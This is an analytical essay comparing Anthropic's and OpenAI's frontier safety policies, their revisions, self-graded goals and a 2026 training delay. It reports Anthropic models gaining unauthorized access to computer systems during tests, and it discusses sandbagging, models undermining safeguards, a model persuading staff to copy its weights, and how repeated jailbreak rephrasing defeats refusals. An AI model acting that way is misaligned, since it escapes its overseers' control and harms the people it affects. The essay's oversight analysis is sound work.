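Every version of the policy allowed for revision, and Anthropic withdrew the promise under its general power to amend. It did not use the published escape clause, so the company's defenders cannot cite that clause to justify the withdrawal. The clause required that a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not arisen. In version 1.0, Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly incremental amendments, such as a new safety level or a modified set of tests, and had described a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency.

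Two people at Anthropic have largely conceded the point. Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to think Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Drake Thomas went further, writing in a discussion that Mowshowitz reproduced that much of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself among those at fault.

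Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, asked when the promise had stopped being firm and whether the staff had known. Thomas replied that there was no such moment. Early versions did not define what a commitment was, and the company had no secret document that did. But discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff as early as January 2025, so when Anthropic repeated its promise to the public that May, its employees could already read proposals to abandon it. A company can't announce every internal proposal, however, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before publication.

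Ó hÉigeartaigh also suspected that Anthropic had used the promise to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted stricter laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment and regretted his share in that. He answered the second charge better, arguing that rules are tried voluntarily to discover which ones fail before they become law, and that precise thresholds set years in advance did fail. This defense is reasonable, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had presented the promise as an experiment from the beginning.

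### Whether breaking it was wrong

Most of these critics do not want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers so unworkable that the company should never have published it, but he still wants the company held to account for making the promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, rather than changing the rule just before a release, but he thinks that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future agreements harder.

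Karnofsky would prefer that people judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a loosened commitment is a bad sign. He worries that companies will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes. But no court enforces a voluntary promise. The main penalty for breaking one is that people become angry and trust the company less. If the public judged every change purely on its merits, it could learn nothing from a promise except what the company currently thinks best. Karnofsky seems to accept part of this, since he wants some friction when the policy changes, but less than there was this time.

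Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment" for its new plans. Thomas proposed "committed to under this policy" as a compromise. Mowshowitz preferred "intending", which is probably more accurate for anything the company can amend before it has to act.

Anthropic has also been criticized for what it did before the politics turned against it. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that companies help shape political will, and that Anthropic's chief executive had spent years dismissing the idea of a pause. GovAI argues more mildly that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation than it does, though GovAI allows that the political environment makes this difficult. Karnofsky's partial answer is that by rewriting its policy, Anthropic truthfully tells governments that companies will not keep the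 risk low without them.

### GovAI's verdict and the November statement

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favorably. They still believe that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. However, they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest withdrawal, accompanied by more disclosure, to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much its own models added to the risk.

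The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Anthropic had other options. It could have kept an unconditional duty to pause if it lacked protections it had already shown it could build. GovAI notes that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it still makes unilaterally. GovAI also lists easy additions the company could have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval before releasing very capable models. Neither would have depended on what competitors did.

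They also worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without disclosing more in return. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company was going to pause for long because of such a policy, so little is lost when companies admit it. That may be true of a pause, but it is less clearly true of the smaller sacrifices a company might make to avoid having to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

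The criticism returned in November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organizers also cited the decision to drop the unilateral commitment to pause. The charge of racing is hard to deny. Anthropic's best answer is its February argument that, if others will build such systems anyway, it is better to have a careful developer among the leaders. That argument and the case against pausing alone both depend on the same effect on competitors, which has not been measured.

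More than a thousand people signed within a week, but that number probably overstates support for restoring the pause commitment. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and the second group presumably does not want the commitment back.

In April, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would find a reason to continue however risky its models became. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for long and gave up something important by doing so. On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

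## The non-binding goals that replaced Anthropic's promise

No rule required that delay, because Anthropic had by then replaced its promise to pause with a list of dated goals. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish this list, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are meant to be "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic promises to grade its own progress publicly, but does not regard the goals as hard commitments.

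The Roadmap was Anthropic's second attempt at rule-writing, and Karnofsky had been involved in both attempts. This time Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach by a certain date. Insiders should find it easy to predict their own company's work a few months ahead, so the results are a fair test of their judgment.

### How the goals turned out

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the original wording of every goal the company has finished or changed, and sometimes notes how confident the company was. The goals still running are in the Roadmap itself, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 19 October. In the table, a dash marks a goal that is still running and so has no result to compare with the company's confidence.

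| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished 29 March; no new goal set |
| Study isolated networks (Phase 1) | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved", without physical controls |
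| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | Declared met on 8 July |
| Build a prototype of provable inference | 30 September 2026 | None given | Built |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly met; retired 19 October |
| Automate red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | – | Running |
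| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | – | Running |
| Make many smaller security improvements | 1 July 2027 | – | Running; extended in October |
| Propose rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | – | Running; added in October |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | – | Running; added in October |

By its own account, Anthropic met four of the seven closed goals roughly as first written. It had finished its proposals for policymakers by 8 July, but may have finished them earlier and so met that goal on time too. This is about the record one would hope for, since meeting all seven would have suggested that the goals weren't ambitious. If each goal had a 70% chance of success, Anthropic would meet about five of the seven on average, and all seven only 8% of the time (0.7⁷).

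But some of the successes were easy. The two goals in which Anthropic had high confidence throughout were to choose some projects and to write an internal report, both within six weeks. The report concerned customers whose data Anthropic agrees not to keep, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised that after the report it would either set a new goal or announce that it would not, and it did the latter. It had started a major project on data retention and thought that other internal processes would ensure the work continued. That may be true, but the main argument for the Roadmap is that public goals help to get such work done. Anthropic can likewise meet its new goal on the pace of AI development without making a proposal, by explaining why it has none.

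Anthropic's most impressive result was in automated red-teaming, in which a program attacks the company's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders for jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It tested its program on eight questions, each against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The program beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied it in the other. It took one to two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting this goal but met it almost three months early, so the insiders were too cautious in this case.

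The comparison was slightly narrower than the goal, which had also covered chemical weapons. A program could also beat the best entry without matching everyone's combined abilities. If the outsiders found 20 different weaknesses and the program found a single one worse than any of them, the program would win the comparison, but a company that relied on it would miss the other 20. Anthropic judged its findings more substantial in aggregate and plans to publish a fuller account.

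The isolated-network study was meant to show how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with its systems cut off from outside networks except through a few controlled connections. By 15 May, the company was to list what this would require and make a first estimate of the cost and time. Ten days before that deadline, and less than five weeks after setting it, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, which turned a six-week task into a six-month one. It said it had shifted resources to the many smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more good. Anthropic had warned that it might give the isolated-network project lower priority, but only after Phase 1.

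In May Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments, begun using some of the controls, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security controls because it prioritized other work. Anthropic seems to have become more optimistic over those five months, though the two statements don't conflict, since running finished models in isolation is presumably easier than isolating a whole research company.

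Provable inference is a way of signing a model's outputs to show which weights produced them, so that the company would notice if an attacker had altered the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems. The company now signs all its internal model traffic, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault. It has since renamed the project "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could provide the same assurance. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page includes a research post on the project, so outsiders have more to judge it by than the company's own grade.

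### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic fell short most clearly on the goal about Claude's Constitution, which describes the values and behavior the company wants its models to have. It had high confidence in most of its planned alignment assessments, but only moderate confidence in the part that used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The results were roughly the reverse of what it expected. Interpretability evidence appeared in all the recent system cards, but Anthropic did less red-teaming of its safety arguments than it had intended. This red-teaming includes checking whether its assessments can catch models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Anthropic already knew in February that its earlier exercises had been too limited.

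Anthropic also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a later repeat found nothing either. These results are a weaker reason to drop this check than they would be for a check for common faults, because it looked for egregious conflicts, which should be rare, so it ought to find nothing most of the time. Anthropic had also designed it to catch only problems that Claude could detect.

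Seven weeks before it retired the goal, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which discussed cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Yet the alignment part of the Roadmap now has no goal with a target date, only a plan to keep the public Constitution current.

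Anthropic had said it would try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't carry them out. It said it retired this one for a different reason, to reconsider which goals are most effective for alignment. Outsiders can't tell how much the unfinished red-teaming contributed to the decision.

### What a self-graded record can show

GovAI expected this problem when version 3.0 came out. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is in effect "grading its own homework", as GovAI put it. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published its assessments of its progress without checking whether they were justified.

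The grades are most believable when they are unfavorable to the company, as with the red-teaming that fell short. The archive also lets readers check some of the edits. In July, for example, Anthropic changed the date for the isolated-network study from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. Anthropic (2026) had already given 30 September in the update log of the May version, which supports that explanation over a second postponement.

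Even accurate grades wouldn't show that the goals were sufficient. The old policy tied safeguards to what models could do, whereas the Roadmap ties them to dates, which stay the same if models improve faster than expected. Anthropic thought its models might dramatically accelerate AI research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. It declared its AI research threshold met in November 2026, but its goal of monitoring all critical AI development was not due until January. Anthropic had retired the alignment goal three weeks earlier, although its policy still lists alignment assessments and red-teaming among its plans for that threshold.

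Anthropic judged better with the Roadmap than with its old policy, predicting its own work over a few months fairly well, largely because it chose something easier to predict. The old policy had failed on harder questions, such as when models would become dangerous and what would then keep the risk low. The Roadmap's results provide little evidence about those questions.

### The delay of November 2026

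In the essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Because it did not yet meet that standard, the company moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

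Anthropic had separately paused general releases of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had met its goal for finding jailbreaks, so it evidently learned to find weaknesses faster than it could fix them. It also limited its own use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

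Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had given the broader reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. But he still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely.

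The six-week delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and staff who improve their methods on smaller models can start the large training run with a better design. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points to a footnote in which Amodei expects this research to recover some of the delay, "but far from all". Both could be right if Amodei meant Anthropic's own schedule and Lifland meant the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

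As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects this to have more effect than the six-week delay, which happens only once. Lifland estimates that keeping up the waits throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

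One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, doubted that the delay was real and asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if such a public claim were a cover for racing ahead. METR and other outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to check the original schedule.

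### Whether the delay undercuts the case for dropping the promise

The policy's wording allowed the delay but does not seem to have required it. Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and that this was also true under version 3.0. It must hold back if it has a clear lead, but Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

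The delay is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, since the company has now held back a training run without any agreement that its competitors would do the same. (OpenAI had paused some of its own training earlier in the autumn.) The two positions are consistent only if a short delay is worthwhile and a long one isn't, which is reasonable. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half of its lead, whereas the old promise had no time limit and might have stopped the company for years while it worked on security against states.

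So the delay weakens the case against a more limited promise than the old one, such as a duty to delay each new generation by up to two months if certain published protections are not ready. It does not show that Anthropic should have kept the old promise. Amodei's explanation already has the form of an if-then commitment, since Anthropic set a standard for its next model, fell short of it and waited. But Amodei did not define the standard in the paragraph announcing the delay. If training starts in January, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic met the standard or decided it could not wait any longer.

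The delay also gives some evidence about the effects of a pause. Karnofsky had expected a pause to hurt the company's standing with investors and help its competitors. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. Investors clearly did not panic, but this is weak evidence about how they respond to a pause. Nolan reports that rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

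It is also uncertain whether Anthropic would do this again. The delay followed public criticism from safety researchers and a protest outside its headquarters, and it came while Amodei was asking Congress for new laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that sometimes circumstances that are hard to see compel it to act. Anthropic could make the next decision easier to judge by tying it to its published goal of monitoring all critical AI development by 1 January. It plans to start training that month.

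## OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework and its 2025 replacement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was in force for sixteen months, until OpenAI replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI attached a log of twelve key changes to the new version, in which it called one of its old methods flawed and presented most of the other changes as clarifications or improvements. It also dropped some duties without listing them in the log.

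### How the beta worked

In the beta, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help. It rated each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. In cybersecurity, a Medium model might make skilled attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks. A High model could by itself find ways to break into well-defended systems. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the general approach, but its author later withdrew most of the praise because the thresholds seemed too high.

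Every model received two ratings in each category. The first described the model without safeguards and determined how well OpenAI had to protect it from theft. The second described the model with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if this second rating was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if the rating was High or below. Staff would record both ratings on a scorecard and update it frequently. They would test again whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and the Safety Advisory Group would call for emergency drills at least once a year.

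OpenAI illustrated the rules with an imaginary model that reaches High in persuasion. In the example, the company holds back the release, protects the weights from foreign disinformation groups and adds safeguards until the model's rating with them in place returns to Medium. OpenAI releases the model after an outside audit confirms the result. The beta therefore allowed OpenAI to release a very capable model, as long as safeguards brought its rating down.

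### Which duties OpenAI carried out

OpenAI did produce scorecards, and when it announced version 2 it listed six releases for which it had published test results, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. But each report covered a particular product, while the beta had described a running record. The GPT-4o report came out in August 2024, about three months after the launch, according to the dates in OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Staff may have kept a fuller record internally, and the beta did not clearly promise to publish one. In version 2, OpenAI renamed the scorecard a Capabilities Report and required one before each release that the framework covers.

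It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept to the testing interval. A model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor should have been tested at least three times, after the first, second and third doublings. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions tests at "multiple checkpoints" but gives no amounts of compute, so outsiders can't compare the tests with the rule.

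Version 2 has no fixed testing interval. OpenAI now tests any new deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, and tests models during development if it forecasts a severe risk. This change is reasonable because effective compute can miss some improvements, although the beta did not rely on compute alone and also called for tests after major algorithmic breakthroughs. OpenAI did not list the removal of the interval in its change log.

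The most serious allegation about testing concerns GPT-4o, the first model on OpenAI's list. In a Washington Post story reprinted by the Sun Journal, three anonymous sources said some safety staff had felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a May 2024 launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* adds that the tests took one week and quotes one source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that a representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, also said the timing was squeezed.

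The short schedule is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim of failure rests on one anonymous person's judgment. The beta framework set no minimum length for testing, so a rushed week did not break a numerical rule. It went against the framework's purpose, though, because OpenAI had wanted its staff to practice resisting "the pressures of our business or our culture".

They were supposed to practice this in the emergency drills. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it was giving drills lower priority and would instead test its safeguards continuously. It called this approach "more durable", which is not an admission of fault. However, attacking a safeguard shows whether it works, while a drill shows whether managers will delay a launch when it doesn't.

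No public record shows clearly whether OpenAI ever held a drill under the beta. In July 2025, it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on existential risks. OpenAI did not select the option for having held a full live drill in the past twelve months, a period that included the beta's last nine months. This is weak evidence that no drill took place, because OpenAI also did not select the option for being able to restore an earlier model quickly, an ability it described in its written answer.

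OpenAI also dropped its promise to test models fine-tuned for misuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). In the log, OpenAI mentions only that version 2 gives more detail about elicitation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had done no such fine-tuning before releasing its latest flagship model, but had tested a version that doesn't refuse requests. It considers this appropriate when it doesn't release the weights.

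That argument covers customers, who can use a model only through OpenAI's systems, but not a thief, who could fine-tune the stolen weights. Under the beta, the results of these tests determined how well OpenAI should guard the weights. The survey answer came after version 2, so it does not show whether OpenAI ran the tests while it was still required to.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on LessWrong, makes two further allegations, that OpenAI ignored its duty to have independent auditors check the scorecard and its duty to search for unknown kinds of risk. OpenAI did let outsiders test some models. The American and British AI safety institutes and METR tested o1, for example. An outside test can serve as an audit if it reproduces the company's findings, which was one of the two methods the beta allowed. The beta also let the Safety Advisory Group decide how often to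 hold audits, so OpenAI could have held very few without breaking the rule. In version 2, OpenAI promises outside tests only when it thinks a release warrants them, which the review calls weaker but more honest.

Some OpenAI staff could not tell whether the company was keeping its promises. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that a former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was divided among separate groups. In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI had promised to make its reports and decisions visible inside the company, with some redactions.

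When asked in July 2025 how far it had put its framework into practice, OpenAI chose "implementation in progress" over "substantially implemented". Goryachev cites a Financial Times report that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team that the beta framework had put in charge of the tests and gave the team's work to senior staff in other groups.

### What OpenAI changed and why

| Change in version 2 | OpenAI's reason | Does it admit a fault? |
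|---|---|---|
| Judge each safeguard instead of re-rating the model | The old approach was "flawed" | Yes |
| Remove the Low and Medium levels | They played no part in operations | Partly |
| Track only risks that meet five criteria | Experience had made priorities clearer | No |
| Move replication and long-range autonomy to research categories | The threat models were not mature enough | Indirectly |
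| Move nuclear and radiological risks to research categories | Full study requires classified information | Indirectly |
| Stop tracking persuasion | It does not meet the criteria and needs other remedies | No |
| Allow looser safeguards if a rival acts recklessly | A rival could raise the risk that everyone faces | No |

The first of these is OpenAI's clearest admission. Staff were supposed to rate a model with its safeguards by repeating the tests they had run without them. Suppose a model without safeguards answers 80 of 100 questions about making a weapon, and OpenAI then trains it to refuse such questions 95% of the time. It would then answer about 4, and its rating would fall. But someone determined to get an answer can keep rephrasing the question. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the refusal, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%.

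The LessWrong reviewer makes the same criticism, calling the old method "totally inadequate" because users can get around safeguards that work well against simple requests. OpenAI didn't explain the flaw in the log, but it must have known about jailbreaks in 2023, since it listed jailbreak monitoring in the beta among its existing practices. But it had also told testers to look for the worst known case, which could include jailbreaks. The flaw probably did no harm while the beta was in force, since OpenAI stated in April 2025 that none of its models had yet been capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards.

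Still, this was a mistake about how to test a language model, something OpenAI did every day. An outsider with much less experience could see the problem.

Under version 2, OpenAI identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm, chooses safeguards against each and measures how well they work. It may release a model rated High if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The earlier rule barred the release of any model still rated above Medium after safeguards, so the two rules differ less than Goldman and Kahn's contrast suggests. The more important difference is that OpenAI replaced a poor test with a better one but made the fairly definite pass mark vague. The reviewer complains that the new standard could describe what is needed at any level of danger, and that OpenAI doesn't explain how confident it must be that the standard is met.

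### Fewer levels and a shorter list

OpenAI removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. It could release a model rated Medium or below, but that only meant the model was not High, and no decision depended on whether it was Low or Medium. OpenAI was conceding that part of its scale had no practical use. The lower levels did give readers some warning, however, because a move from Low to Medium showed that a model was getting closer to High. OpenAI had argued in the beta that grading risks this way would help it prepare for growing threats.

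The five criteria are that a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI based the criteria partly on a framework published by Meta. The criteria make the list of risks easier to defend, but requiring a risk to be measurable can exclude a danger merely because nobody has a good test for it.

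OpenAI responded to this problem by adding a second list, of research categories, and promised to study these risks and develop tests for them. The list includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and models undermining their own safeguards. Neither had its own category in the beta. OpenAI also began to require protection against misaligned models during large-scale internal use, at least for models that reach High in cybersecurity. The reviewer welcomes these improvements.

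The list also weakened some old rules. In the beta, a model that could survive and copy itself profitably with minimal human instruction counted as Critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further without safeguards that lowered the rating. Under version 2, the "potential response" to such a model is to start tracking the risk. Anthropic had demoted autonomous replication in a similar way six months earlier. OpenAI's explanation, that the threat models were immature, suggests it had set a firm limit in 2023 on something it did not yet understand well. Its explanation for nuclear weapons is harder to accept as a new discovery, because their design was already classified when OpenAI wrote the beta.

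### Persuasion

OpenAI's beta framework defined the Critical risk level for persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI called this a superhuman threat and warned that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. A model at the High level would be as persuasive as a person capable of changing a whole country, and one at the Medium level would be as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece.

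In version 2, OpenAI did not include persuasion as either a tracked or a research category. It wrote that it already bans the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates people who try, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where content came from. It also said that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria, but didn't specify which of the five it fails.

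This argument is a good one for persuasion at the Medium level, and perhaps at High. A propaganda campaign usually takes many messages over a long period, so a company that monitors its users has a chance to notice and stop it, whereas a single answer with a recipe for a weapon may be enough to cause harm. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion is also harder to test before release and more ambiguous than the other risks. Persuasive ability can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

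OpenAI has also reversed some harm of this kind. After releasing an update to GPT-4o, it found that the model had become too flattering and agreeable, and it restored an earlier version. The episode supports the view that monitoring can catch such problems, although the tests before release did not prevent this one.

None of these remedies would be reliable against a model at the Critical level. Monitoring depends on people who read the flagged conversations and decide how to respond. Restoring an older model requires managers who want to restore it, and a new law requires politicians who want to pass it. A model that can convince almost anyone could convince these people too. Persuasion would then meet the criteria that OpenAI says it fails, since control of a government could lead to thousands of deaths and the people able to undo the damage might no longer want to.

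OpenAI's best defense would be that persuasion this strong may be impossible, since nobody has shown that any message can move almost everyone against their own interests. But OpenAI did not make this argument, and the argument would support putting persuasion among the research categories, which are for risks that nobody yet understands well enough to track.

Usage rules also don't prevent a model from manipulating OpenAI's own employees, which could happen before any customer had access to it. The beta included sample tests of whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights to a new location or run code with a hidden backdoor. Version 2 covers part of this danger, since it mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards. OpenAI therefore dropped the mass manipulation of opinion more completely than the manipulation of its staff.

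Critics mostly objected to the direction of the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies would give risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

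Persuasion later reappeared as "harmful manipulation", one of the main risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release. It sets out three levels for each of the other risks but none for harmful manipulation, though it published four levels for persuasion in 2023.

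This is better evidence of a fault in the beta than anything OpenAI wrote when it removed persuasion. If the 2023 scale had worked, the company could have reused it. More likely, OpenAI had published thresholds it did not know how to measure, as Anthropic had with its sixfold buffer. Its practical knowledge may have helped it recognize this, but it responded by ending its tests for the risk, including at the level where its new remedies are weakest.

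### The clause on competitors

Version 2 added an escape clause that the beta lacked. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it. Anthropic's 2024 clause did not require the company to remain more protective than its rival.

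OpenAI described the addition as a clarification of its focus on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what already exists. That understates the change, because the beta's limits on release did not depend on what competitors did.

The duty to remain more protective than a reckless rival does little by itself to limit risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of misuse attempts, a rival's stop 50%, and an attacker tries each model once, with independent chances of success. The attacker succeeds at least once 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI lowers its figure to 51%, it is still more protective than the rival, but the attacker now succeeds 74.5% of the time. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, which makes it the most important condition. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

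Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to version 2 by saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The LessWrong reviewer was more favorable, despite not trusting OpenAI to remain more protective than its rivals. The reviewer thought a promise to announce any change was better than silence and might make it easier for the company to admit its safeguards were inadequate.

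That benefit depends on OpenAI using the clause openly, and another part of version 2 may make the clause unnecessary. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models. It could conclude that weaker safeguards are enough because a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI might never have to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

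OpenAI had no safeguards to lower for Critical models because it had left specifying them to a later update. It had not finished that update by August 2026, when, Axios reported, it determined that its Astra model may have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

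## OpenAI's highest risk level and the 2026 rewrite of its framework

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined two risk levels: High, for models that make existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

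### What version 2 required

For each of the three risks it tracked, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere in the document, it required safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is still in development, and additional safeguards even for a model it only forecast to become Critical. The safeguards would have to hold against malicious people, including employees, and against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions.

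The halt is less strict than it sounds, because it ends once OpenAI has specified the standard, even if OpenAI has not done the engineering needed to meet it. The separate duty to have sufficient safeguards covers that engineering, but without the standard, no one can tell what counts as sufficient.

OpenAI wrote no such standard in April 2025. It gave example safeguards only for High models and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. This was reasonable, since nobody could yet test safeguards against abilities that no model had. But OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year. When it published its separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it still had not written the standard, and ten weeks later it had a model that might be Critical.

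### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Version 2's requirements at the High level had already led to a dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the model lacked safeguards against misalignment that the framework required, and that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

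The text gives OpenAI's reading some support, but not much. In the table entry for High cybersecurity models, OpenAI mentioned long-range autonomy in the risk column, where it warned that a model with both cybersecurity and autonomy capabilities might get past its technical controls. In the safeguards column, it required protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. One can argue that the risk column implies such a condition, but the plainer reading is that it doesn't.

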